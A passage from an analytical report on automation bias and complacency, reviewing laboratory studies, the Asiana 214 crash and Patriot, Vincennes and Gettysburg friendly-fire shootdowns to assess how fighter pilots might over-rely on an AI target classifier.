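The aided students did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses where the aid was right and losing about 6 where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless took the gap in responses as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The aid did net harm only if a mistake on the events where it failed was more than about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on the others. All mistakes are equally serious in a game with buttons, but in air combat the ratio could easily be higher than 1.8, since a wrong directive may mean shooting down an airliner.

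The students underrated the aid, estimating that it gave correct directives about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Yet they relied on it even when the gauges in front of them showed that it was wrong. A researcher who used only a questionnaire would have concluded that these students needed more confidence in the system.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that teams and people working alone were equally prone to omission and commission errors. According to Skitka's report, 144 students worked in 48 pairs or alone, with six opportunities for each kind of error. On average they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to every directive made no difference. Explicit training about the two errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 under the usual instructions, but did not reduce omission errors.

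The second crew member in that experiment had 75 multiplication problems to solve and could not press the response buttons, which limited how well the pairs could work as a crew. But Skitka reports that a companion simulator study with pilots also found automation bias in two-person crews. A fighter pilot with a wingman or a controller therefore cannot assume that someone else has checked the label, particularly if they all see the same one.

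Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, found that professional controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than by hand. When the automation was imperfect, their performance fell significantly, although they felt more confident about working without it than when it was reliable. They noticed that the system was poor, but apparently could not make up for its failures.

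### Organising information or recommending an action

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007) used a task closer to weapons use. Eighteen participants decided which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. In one condition, the aid only organised the relevant information. In three others, it supported the decision itself, and the strongest form recommended a single option. The experimenters also varied how often the aid was right.

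Reliable aids of all kinds sped up decisions. When a generally reliable aid gave wrong advice, accuracy fell more with the three decision aids than with the one that organised information. When the aid was unreliable overall, wrong output reduced accuracy with both kinds. A plausible explanation is that people stopped checking the data behind a recommendation when the aid had a good record, whereas with the information aid they still had to work out the answer themselves.

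In a fighter, this suggests that a "fire now" recommendation is riskier than a display of the radar type, the transponder reply and the aircraft's route, even if the same model produces both. The experiment does not establish how much riskier, because participants chose how to attack targets already known to be enemies and so could not shoot down a friend by believing a wrong identification.

### Why people follow wrong advice

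The oldest explanation is that people use automated advice as a mental shortcut. They may fail to look at the other evidence, or they may look at it and discount it because it contradicts the computer. Skitka tried to separate these two possibilities by giving 70 students a written scenario in which they were flying an airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer indicated a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges.

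Skitka scored each choice +1 for the computer and −1 for the gauges. The average was 0.01, so students had no overall preference. They generally followed whichever source was more reliable and split about evenly when the two were equal. Skitka concludes that commission errors come from not looking at the contrary evidence. If so, designers can reduce them by putting that evidence where the pilot will see it.

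That conclusion goes a little beyond the data. The students had no joystick and no deadline, and they read an exact reliability figure for each source, which a pilot will rarely have. The average also combined two groups, one that leaned towards the computer and one that leaned towards the gauges. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), which reports a later experiment, attributes commission errors both to a failure to take information into account and to a belief in the aid's superior judgement.

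Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, explains why pilots of modern airliners are so tempted not to check. Instruments have become so reliable that pilots judge their situation mainly by whether the displays agree, and many errors are failures to spot the one item that does not fit. Agreement is weaker evidence in a fighter, where several displays may depend on one misread signal.

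Some apparent automation bias may be a preference for action. In most experiments, the aid recommends an action and the contrary evidence implies doing nothing. Skitka reversed this for some of the 61 students in a scenario about a nuclear power station. The students tended to follow whichever source, the computer or the gauges, indicated that they should shut down the reactor. This preference was stronger when failing to act could release radiation. In a similar scenario about a car with possible engine trouble, students preferred to stop if the neighbourhood was safe, but showed no such preference if it was dangerous.

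A cue to fire recommends an action, and holding fire can be fatal to the pilot. Pilots could therefore be more inclined to follow it than a "neutral" label, even with the same trust in the system. These driving scenarios support this only indirectly, because firing carries a risk to other people that stopping a car does not.

Another proposed cause is shared responsibility, in which the pilot leaves the checking to the machine, much as people make less effort in a group. Among the students who used an aid in Skitka's study, those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered after the task, so some may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

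Experiments on whether accountability reduces automation bias have had mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, report that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But imposing accountability on pilots in the 1998 study did not significantly change their performance. Only the pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did better, and they may have been more careful to begin with. In the 2000 experiment, students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Fighter pilots are already accountable for every missile they fire, so reminding them of this is unlikely to help much.

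The effect of believing that the machine is superior is harder to isolate. Skitka's student participants made more errors if they thought the aid improved their accuracy (correlations of 0.44 and 0.59), but on average it did improve their accuracy, so the belief was correct. A better test is to give people the same kind of advice under different labels. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of recent experiments, describes one by Klingbeil and colleagues in which 319 participants decided whether to cooperate with a partner for money. They relied more on advice labelled as coming from AI than on advice labelled as human, even when it contradicted what they knew about the partner. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists relied on advice labelled as AI even though they rated it lower in quality, so people can evidently follow a machine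 without thinking highly of it.

Cao and colleagues tested time pressure directly in an experiment with 40 people, which Romeo and Conti review. Participants looked at a problem, then saw an AI suggestion and had a limited time to decide. They stuck closer to the suggestion when they had less time for the final decision, and trusted their own judgement more when they had longer to look at the problem first. In a spatial reasoning task, though, they resisted the suggestion better even when hurried. The pilot's task in the 40-mile case is more like spatial reasoning than guessing a number, but the pilot is also flying an aircraft and may be about to be shot at. Time pressure probably affects the pilot in the same direction, but the size of the effect could be quite different.

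### Whether the bias persists with machine learning

The original experiments used simple aids, and people might behave differently with a modern classifier. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments with AI or other automated advice, published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven were in health care and, by the reviewers' count, five were in national security.

Some of the medical effects are very large. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions from what was presented as an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. They made these errors with the image in front of them, and a radiologist can look at an image for longer than a pilot can study a track.

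These numbers do not measure automation bias as Skitka defines it, because the most common measure in the review, agreement with wrong advice, includes cases where a person weighed the evidence and reached the wrong conclusion. Romeo and Conti searched for studies of "automation bias" and "over-reliance", which made them more likely to find experiments designed to produce these effects. Their review is good evidence that people still follow wrong advice from AI, but not of how often they would do so in ordinary work.

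Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one of them, by Selten and colleagues, 124 police officers judged incidents such as burglaries and stabbings with the help of recommendations. According to Romeo and Conti, the three studies suggest that professionals accept advice that matches what they already think and doubt advice that does not. A fighter pilot who did this and expected an attack would accept a wrong "hostile" label and question a correct "neutral" one. Romeo and Conti add that this cannot explain why Gaube's radiologists followed advice they had rated poorly. Both patterns may well exist. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to record what pilots believed before they saw the label.

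In the largest study in the review, Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 people to classify aeroplanes, a task related to air combat, and let them change their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. People who knew very little about AI tended to reject the advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew most relied on it most appropriately. If pilots follow the same pattern, a short introductory course on AI could lead them to rely on it too much until they learned more.

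Pilots' experience with one system may also affect how much they trust the next. In an experiment with 45 participants who analysed reconnaissance photographs, Duan and colleagues found that people carried the trust they had learned with one AI over to others, which they do not usually do with human teammates. A pilot whose old classifier was nearly always right might therefore check its replacement too little at first.

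## Complacency and mode confusion in airline cockpits

How often pilots check an automated system depends heavily on what else they have to do. Research on cockpit automation suggests that people with several tasks tend to look least at the one that seems to be running well without them. This is more ordinary than what the word "complacency" suggests, which is laziness or a settled belief that the machine needs no watching.

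### Where attention goes

If a display highlights a change for 10 seconds and a pilot glances at that part of it once every 30 seconds, the pilot has about a one-in-three chance of seeing the highlight. If frequent radio calls lengthen the interval to a minute, the chance falls to one in six, even though the pilot's trust in the system has not changed.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, produced this kind of neglect in the laboratory. Forty people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel, while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. For some participants, the routine's miss rate stayed either low or high throughout. For others, it alternated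 between the two every 10 minutes.

After about 20 minutes, the participants with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those with the changeable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whichever routine they had, so they could evidently read the gauges and recognise a failure. In the full simulation they had less attention to spare, and a routine that never got noticeably worse probably gave them little reason to monitor it closely.

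It is harder to say whether these people were complacent, because complacency depends on how often people check, and the experiment measured how many failures they missed. Someone who divides their attention sensibly among three tasks will still miss some failures. To establish complacency, a researcher would need to record how often people checked and compare that with how often they should have checked, given the consequences of neglecting the other two tasks.

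In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias are overlapping results of the same process, and that attention is central to both. Complacency occurs when a person is monitoring a system, and automation bias when a person is using its advice to make a decision. A pilot who overlooks a second fighter because the AI did not flag it could be showing either.

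The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But Skitka's students made about a third fewer commission errors after explicit training about them, so training may reduce the errors without eliminating them.

### More automation, and what happens when it fails

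If people pay less attention to the tasks a machine handles, automating more should make the machine's failures harder to catch. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Human performance consequences of stages and levels of automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which is higher when a system takes over later stages of a task, such as choosing an action, or does more of the work within a stage.

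A higher degree of automation improved people's performance and tended to reduce their workload while the system worked. When the system failed, people with more automation performed worse and understood the situation less well. This harm was most likely when the system selected actions rather than only analysing information. In a fighter, that is the difference between a display that identifies an aircraft and one that proposes a shot. Rovira's experiment with targets and friendly units found a similar difference, so the evidence does not come from a single laboratory task, but these findings do not establish how large the effect would be in air combat.

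The trade-off depends on how often the system fails. Let f be the share of cases in which it fails, g the benefit of the extra automation when it works, and l the additional loss when it does not. The extra automation is worthwhile if

(1 − f) × g > f × l, or l / g < (1 − f) / f.

If the system fails once in 100 cases, the extra automation does net harm when the loss from a failure is more than 99 times the benefit from a success. If it fails once in 10, the threshold is 9 times. A cue that saves a pilot two seconds might be worth using at the first failure rate but not at the second, particularly if a failure means shooting down an airliner.

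### Losing track of the mode

The experiments above involve automation that makes mistakes, but pilots can also get into trouble with automation that works perfectly if they are wrong about which operating state, or mode, it is in. In the simplest form of this mode confusion, a person gives an instruction that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, argued that advanced airliners had made the problem harder because their automation could change mode without a direct instruction, for instance when the aircraft reached a set altitude. The pilot then has to notice a change they did not ask for.

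On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 of the South Korean airline Asiana struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of its 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, but the airport's glideslope, a radio signal that guides aircraft down the correct path, was out of service. A captain still training on the 777 was flying. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him, and a first officer observed from a seat behind them.

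*Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014) describes the approach, drawing on the official accident report. About five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was 450 feet too high. The pilot set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. Soon afterwards he chose "flight level change" mode, expecting it to bring the aircraft down faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was above them, so the nose rose and the engines began to deliver more thrust.

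The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. The autothrottle, which moves the levers automatically, had been active until then, but moving them by hand put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them. From then on, only the pilot was controlling the aircraft's speed, but the pilot thought the autothrottle was doing it.

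| Moment | What the pilot believed | What the automation did | What the crew could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| He selects flight level change | The aircraft will descend faster | It starts a climb towards 3,000 feet | 3,000 feet in the altitude selector |
| He pulls the levers to idle | The autothrottle will go back to controlling speed | The autothrottle goes into HOLD | "HOLD" in green on the mode display |
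| Speed drops below the target | The autothrottle will keep the speed safe | The levers stay at idle | Falling airspeed, idle levers and, soon, red approach lights |

At 500 feet, the airspeed was exactly on the target of 137 knots but still falling, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). A glance at the airspeed would have reassured the crew. Two other signs indicated that they should abandon the landing: the thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when about 700 was needed. But continuing was normal. Lacagnina quotes an industry estimate that crews continue about 97% of such unstable approaches to landing.

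Cox, one of the NTSB's investigators, writes in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that 28 seconds passed between the speed first dropping below 137 knots and someone advancing the thrust levers. His colleague William Bramble estimated that the instructor took about 17 seconds to notice the low speed and the pilot flying took at least 24 (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Lasting Impact*). According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the aircraft was at 90 feet and 110 knots when the instructor called "speed", and by then it could no longer climb away.

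### Why three pilots missed it

The mode display highlighted the change for 10 seconds. If three people each had an independent one-in-three chance of noticing it, at least one would notice it about 70% of the time. This crew's chances were not independent, because the same late, hurried approach was occupying both captains and nobody expected a change. The airline's procedures also required the pilot to announce that he was selecting flight level change, but he did not, and the instructor was busy with the flaps at that moment.

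Another cue was missing because of how the pilot handled the aircraft. When a 777 slows down, the pilot has to pull harder on the control column, unless they adjust the trim to relieve the force. Bramble explained that this pilot had not trimmed and was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force at the normal approach speed, so a few more pounds were hard to notice. He may have picked up the habit flying the Airbus A320, where he did not trim by hand.

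The pilot's belief about the autothrottle was also reasonable, given what most pilots knew. The 777 has a "wake-up" feature that engages the autothrottle if the speed falls too low. With the flaps in the landing position, Cox gives the threshold as 8 knots below the reference speed, or 124 knots on this flight. But the feature does not work in HOLD. Informa Markets points out that, paradoxically, the feature would have engaged the autothrottle if it had been fully disconnected, but did not because it was still connected in HOLD.

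Boeing's manual was unclear about this exception, and the simulator session that demonstrated the feature left it out. FlightGlobal reported that a test pilot from the US aviation regulator, flying a 787 with a similar system, had not understood it either. One Asiana ground instructor had warned his students, including the pilot of this flight, about the exception. The classroom warning apparently had less effect than seeing the protection work in a simulator.

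The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectancy, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. The crew's mistaken belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed explains a good deal of this apparent complacency. Had the belief been correct, a busy pilot could sensibly have attended to the descent path instead. The pilots' trust was roughly right for the autothrottle in its speed mode, but badly wrong for the mode it was in. They were also doing what the airline had taught them, since Asiana wanted its crews to use as much automation as possible.

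### Who has the last word

Boeing designed HOLD so that pilots could adjust the thrust without first disconnecting the autothrottle. Lincoln Daily News, reporting on a hearing into the crash, describes the design as consistent with Boeing's philosophy of leaving the pilot in charge. In this crash, the pilot had taken control of the thrust without knowing it.

CSET compares that philosophy with Airbus's. An Airbus has "hard" limits, which prevent maneuvers that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. In a Boeing the limits are "soft", so the system warns the pilot, who can override it. CSET considers both approaches safe if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots, and it illustrates the risks of each with accidents.

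New software called MCAS contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not told them enough about it. On Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, ice caused inconsistent speed readings in 2009, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft amid many alerts, and some critics argued that years of protection by automation had eroded pilots' skills. A few accidents cannot establish that consistency matters more than the choice of philosophy, but in all three, as at San Francisco, the aircraft behaved in ways the crews did not understand.

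The designers of a fighter face the same choice, but with more functions to separate. Suppose an AI both flies the aircraft and watches for new threats, and the pilot grabs the stick to refuse an attack. The AI might stop flying but keep watching, or it might stop doing both. If the pilot wrongly assumes that it is still watching, an empty warning display will seem to mean that there are no new threats. Britain, Italy and Japan each plan to choose their own drones for their shared fighter, so the effect of an override could also differ between drones. A pilot in a fight is unlikely to work this out from a small word on a display.

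### How far the airline evidence carries over

Competing tasks made people miss failures in the 1993 experiment. This finding should carry over well to fighter pilots, who have many competing tasks and often no second person in the cockpit. A pilot might pay more attention to a "hostile" label than to a gauge in a game because the label concerns the pilot's own survival, but the Asiana crew did not watch their airspeed closely enough even though their survival depended on it.

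Airline automation and AI classifiers are less alike in reliability. An autothrottle almost always does what its designers intended, while a classifier makes mistakes even when nothing is broken, and makes more of them when conditions change. Participants in Parasuraman's experiment stayed more alert when the automation's reliability varied, but they could see on the gauges when it had missed something. Fighter pilots may not get the same benefit, because they may train for years with a classifier that performs steadily against familiar aircraft and encounter its weaknesses only in war.

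An adversary can also choose when those weaknesses appear. Ice on a speed sensor is not timed to do the most harm, but an enemy can keep a radar mode secret until a war begins, or let the classifier succeed on unimportant tracks before trying to deceive it on an important one. If deception raised the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the limit in the earlier formula would fall from 99 to 9. A degree of automation that made sense in peacetime could then do net harm, even with unchanged software.

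The biggest difference between airline cockpits and air combat is feedback. The Asiana crew had a correct airspeed reading, thrust levers they could touch and a runway in full view. A fighter pilot has no instrument that shows the true allegiance of an aircraft 40 miles away. Airline pilots also learn from ordinary flights, and those in a 2012 study that Bramble cited estimated that 42% of their learning about autoflight systems came this way. Fighter pilots have no equivalent for an AI whose hardest cases occur only in combat, so they could keep a mistaken idea of it for much longer.

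The time available to airline and combat pilots can be more similar than one might expect. The Asiana crew had 28 seconds between the first low speed and the late application of thrust, and the pilot in the 40-mile case has 45 seconds to decide. If that pilot took 24 seconds to notice a problem, the aircraft would be 8 nautical miles closer together. The pilot would then have 21 seconds to understand the problem and act, and many fights would leave less time.

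In the laboratory, the neglect appeared after about 20 minutes in participants who were new to the system. An engagement may be much shorter than that, but the neglect could already be present when it starts, because a fighter pilot would bring habits from months of training and could have spent an hour on patrol with the AI. The airline evidence is therefore a good reason to expect missed failures and mode confusion in a fighter, but it can't be used to estimate how often either would occur.

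### Guiding the pilot's attention

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, by Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa, describes an experiment closer to fighter combat than any of the airline studies. Participants flew through live combat manoeuvres while autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft, though this control was simulated. During the manoeuvres, they worked on other tasks connected with the fight, with and without a system designed to help them divide their attention. The researchers recorded eye gaze, head position, workload, task performance and trust, much as the same laboratory had in its nine-pilot dogfight study.

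With the attention system, participants performed better overall, reported or showed more trust, and had a lower cognitive workload. If neglect comes from a shortage of attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey argue, then helping pilots direct their attention is a more promising remedy than telling them to be careful. The result is also more relevant than one from a desktop game because it comes from real flight, with the physical strain of combat manoeuvres.

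Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to warrant it. Pilots who felt more at ease and got more of their other work done could also be worse at catching the agent's mistakes. The decisive test would insert faults into the agent's flying, or wrong labels into its threat display, and count how many the pilots caught with the attention system on and off. It would also need some trials in which the attention system failed to direct the pilot to a fault, since a pilot who gets used to being told where to look may stop looking elsewhere.

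## Air defence systems that shot down friendly or civilian aircraft

Air defence crews resemble fighter pilots more than airline pilots do, because they have to decide whether to fire at an aircraft they know only from sensors. Most of the evidence comes from two American systems, the Army's ground-based Patriot and the Navy's ship-based Aegis. Both track aircraft by radar and can launch missiles without a human command if the crew sets them to do so. Their crews have shot down friendly fighters and an airliner. Automation bias is a common explanation for these cases, but it fits some much better than others.

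### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot batteries shot down two coalition fighters during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April. Three aircrew died, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, and the pilot attacked the system, believing it was an enemy missile site.

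CSET describes two modes for identifying tracks with the Patriot system. In manual mode, a crew member identifies each track. In automatic mode, the system does so from the track's location, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions. Firing also has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system ranks the threats and a person orders each launch, which is management by consent. In automatic mode, the system fires at any track that meets set criteria unless a person stops it. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, but CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement against a wrongly identified track.

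The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system had classified one of the friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Patriot battery had mistaken the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile. In 2004, a British Ministry of Defence board of inquiry reported that Patriot's criteria for identifying such missiles were broad enough to cover many types from around the world, and that the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's IFF signal, probably because its own IFF equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed that a missile was heading for their radar, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

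The Patriot crew had little other information against which to check the system's classification. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that other units could have given them. Waiting was probably their best option, since the inquiry thought Patriot would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, they had trained to fire early and trust the system, and their drills had prepared them for generic threats rather than false alarms.

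Much less is public about the F/A-18. The Defense Science Board's full report is secret, and its summary omits how long the crew had and what evidence they could have consulted. The board admits that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. It did find that the encrypted IFF mode that coalition forces used to recognise each other performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

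During the 30-day campaign, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were against friends. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time, which puts the error rate at about one in 20,000 sorties, and that would look excellent in a test. A crew that knew the 18% figure would have had good reason to doubt a "missile" label, even from a system that was almost never wrong about a friendly aircraft.

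The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot for many years, thought its crews were only nominally in control and trusted the automation uncritically. He blamed training that drilled routines instead of developing judgement. If he is right, switching Patriot from automatic to semi-automatic engagement does little by itself, because a crew that has learned only to agree with the system will approve every engagement it recommends.

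Automation bias is a fair but partial description of the Tornado shootdown. The crew acted on the system's label after very little searching, but they had access to hardly any contrary evidence and were doing what the Army had taught them. Much of the fault was in the training, the broad criteria and the missing communications, whereas the term implies a weakness in the operators. There is too little public evidence to apply the term confidently to the F/A-18 shootdown.

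### What Aegis recorded aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and the Iranian military, and was flying towards the ship.

CSET states that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeats this claim and presents the shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. Kahn co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent sources for the claim.

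The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which consists mainly of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report on the Navy's investigation, found that the Aegis system on USS Vincennes tracked the airliner accurately. Aegis also recorded the airliner's IFF reply, code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use, but it never labelled the aircraft civilian. An operator first labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required that label for every track that originated in Iran. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the report that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgement. The crew therefore did not reject correct advice from Aegis, because it gave them accurate data but did not identify the aircraft.

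The wrong identification came from a separate IFF unit. Its operator had to move the area it was checking by hand to follow an aircraft, and he left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The unit then displayed a military reply, Mode II code 1100. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, atmospheric conditions carried radio signals unusually far that day, and the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, most likely an F-14 fighter. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, so the operator announced an F-14. Another crew member then added "F-14" to the track on the large shared display, where the operator's mistake looked like information from the system.

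The Department of Defense report compares the ship's recordings with what the crew said at the time or remembered later:

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 6:47 | 47 nautical miles away, 900 feet, code 6760 | Unknown, assumed enemy |
| 6:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, code 6760 only | An F-14 with military code 1100 |
| 6:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Falling altitude, reported soon afterwards |
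| 6:54 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet, climbing at 380 knots | About 7,800 feet, descending at 445 knots |

The captain, Will Rogers, turned the firing key at 6:54:05. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds but had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

The crew made some of the available checks. The identification operator looked at the airline timetable, but the flight had left 27 minutes late. After the F-14 announcement, a petty officer queried the aircraft's transponder again and received only a Mode III response. One officer jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Nobody properly made the simplest check, which was to read the aircraft's altitude. Rogers's air-warfare adviser had a readout in front of him showing the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the reports of a descent without looking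 at it. The senior officers' large displays could not show altitude.

Navy medical officers thought the petty officer who reported the descent might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he already expected. Fogarty also considered it possible that the petty officer had read out the falling range and others had heard it as altitude. The recordings do contain the figure of 7,800 feet, but from 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling. Airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study likewise remembered cues that had not been there when they made their decision.

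Aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the same track was a civilian flight. Their captain judged it no threat to his ship because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, past experience and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. This suggests that the data allowed a better decision, though the decision was easier on a ship that was not in a gunfight or in the aircraft's path.

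Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crowe thought that without the F-14 label, the track would have remained an assumed enemy and Rogers would probably have fired anyway. He also doubted that the false report of a descent was decisive, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought it might have been. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that treated every track from Iran as an assumed enemy. If Crowe was right, the default label contributed more to the shootdown than the misread displays did.

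The decisive errors were people trusting other people over accurate instruments, so automation bias is the wrong term for most of what happened, although the operator did rely on an IFF reading without checking where it came from. In Fogarty's opinion, Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the information from the ship's computers. Algorithm aversion is also the wrong term, because nobody on board is known to have considered a recommendation from Aegis and rejected it.

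### Two organisations with similar machines

CSET uses Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can bias how its people use a machine. The two systems have similar functions, including automatic identification and firing. The Army preferred to let Patriot work automatically because missiles leave so little time to respond. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track, which they could do manually even when Aegis was in an automatic mode.

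Navy training also encouraged doubts about the equipment. A 1991 manual quoted by CSET warns that IFF may not be working properly and recommends getting as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the crew must assume that the contact is an enemy. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder could therefore still be treated as an enemy, despite the manual's warning about IFF. The standing order in the Gulf endangered an airliner in a similar way.

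The comparison supports CSET's point that a preference for human decisions does not rule out mistakes, but it cannot show whether the Army or the Navy had the better approach. Patriot was defending troops against ballistic missiles in 2003, while the Vincennes was close to an enemy airfield in 1988, and these different tasks could easily explain a difference in results. Both services also had to decide how to label a track before anyone had identified it. Designers of a fighter's display will have to decide that too, and "unknown" is a safer starting label than "assumed enemy" if the pilot may have no time to revise it.

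### Gettysburg and the missing reply

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The pilot and weapons officer ejected and survived. The cruiser also fired at a second Super Hornet approaching a minute behind the first, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the investigation the Navy released a year later.

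The Houthis, a Yemeni rebel group, had been firing drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the carrier's group that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jets for more of these missiles. The ship's IFF had failed intermittently during the deployment. It sometimes displayed old replies, left out encrypted ones or failed to match a reply to the right track. The ship had also repeatedly lost Link 16, the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage while a helicopter was landing and restored it only shortly before the engagements. A radar aircraft overhead was also having radar problems.

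The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose 1 in 5 unidentified tracks is a missile, which never answers IFF, and 95 in 100 friendly aircraft do answer. Silence is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friend, so it raises the odds of a missile from 1:4 to 20:4, and the probability from 20% to 83%. If the ship's IFF is dead, friends and missiles are equally silent and the probability stays at 20%, but a crew unaware of the fault would treat the track as a probable missile.

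Investigators found failures in training and teamwork as well as technical failures. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days and had rejoined it three days before the shootdown. Although the ship was responsible for the group's air defence, its crew took no part in planning the group's 21 December strikes on Yemen, which took place a few hours before the shootdown. Some crew members did not follow procedures, and others did not challenge those crew members forcefully enough. Calls to cease fire were either not heard or not followed.

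The investigation found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available". He had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him regain it. TWZ does not report how long he had to decide. The crew could have checked the landing pattern and what the other ships knew about the returning jets, and they had another chance to do so before the second launch.

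TWZ's account reports no finding that a wrong recommendation from Aegis caused the identification, or that excessive trust in one led to the shot. The crew may have relied too much on their displays because nobody had told them about the IFF fault, but the main failure was that people did not pass on what they already knew about the equipment. Blaming automation bias would be a guess, and it would draw attention away from more mundane remedies. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis software and has started 15 training initiatives. It found that the IFF software problem also affected other ships.

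### From the control room to the cockpit

Trained military crews with powerful radars have fired at the wrong aircraft within a minute or a few minutes. The usual argument from these cases is that a fighter pilot with an AI adviser and 45 seconds will be at least as likely to make the same mistake. The pilot is also short of time, but the rest of the argument depends on how similar the two situations are.

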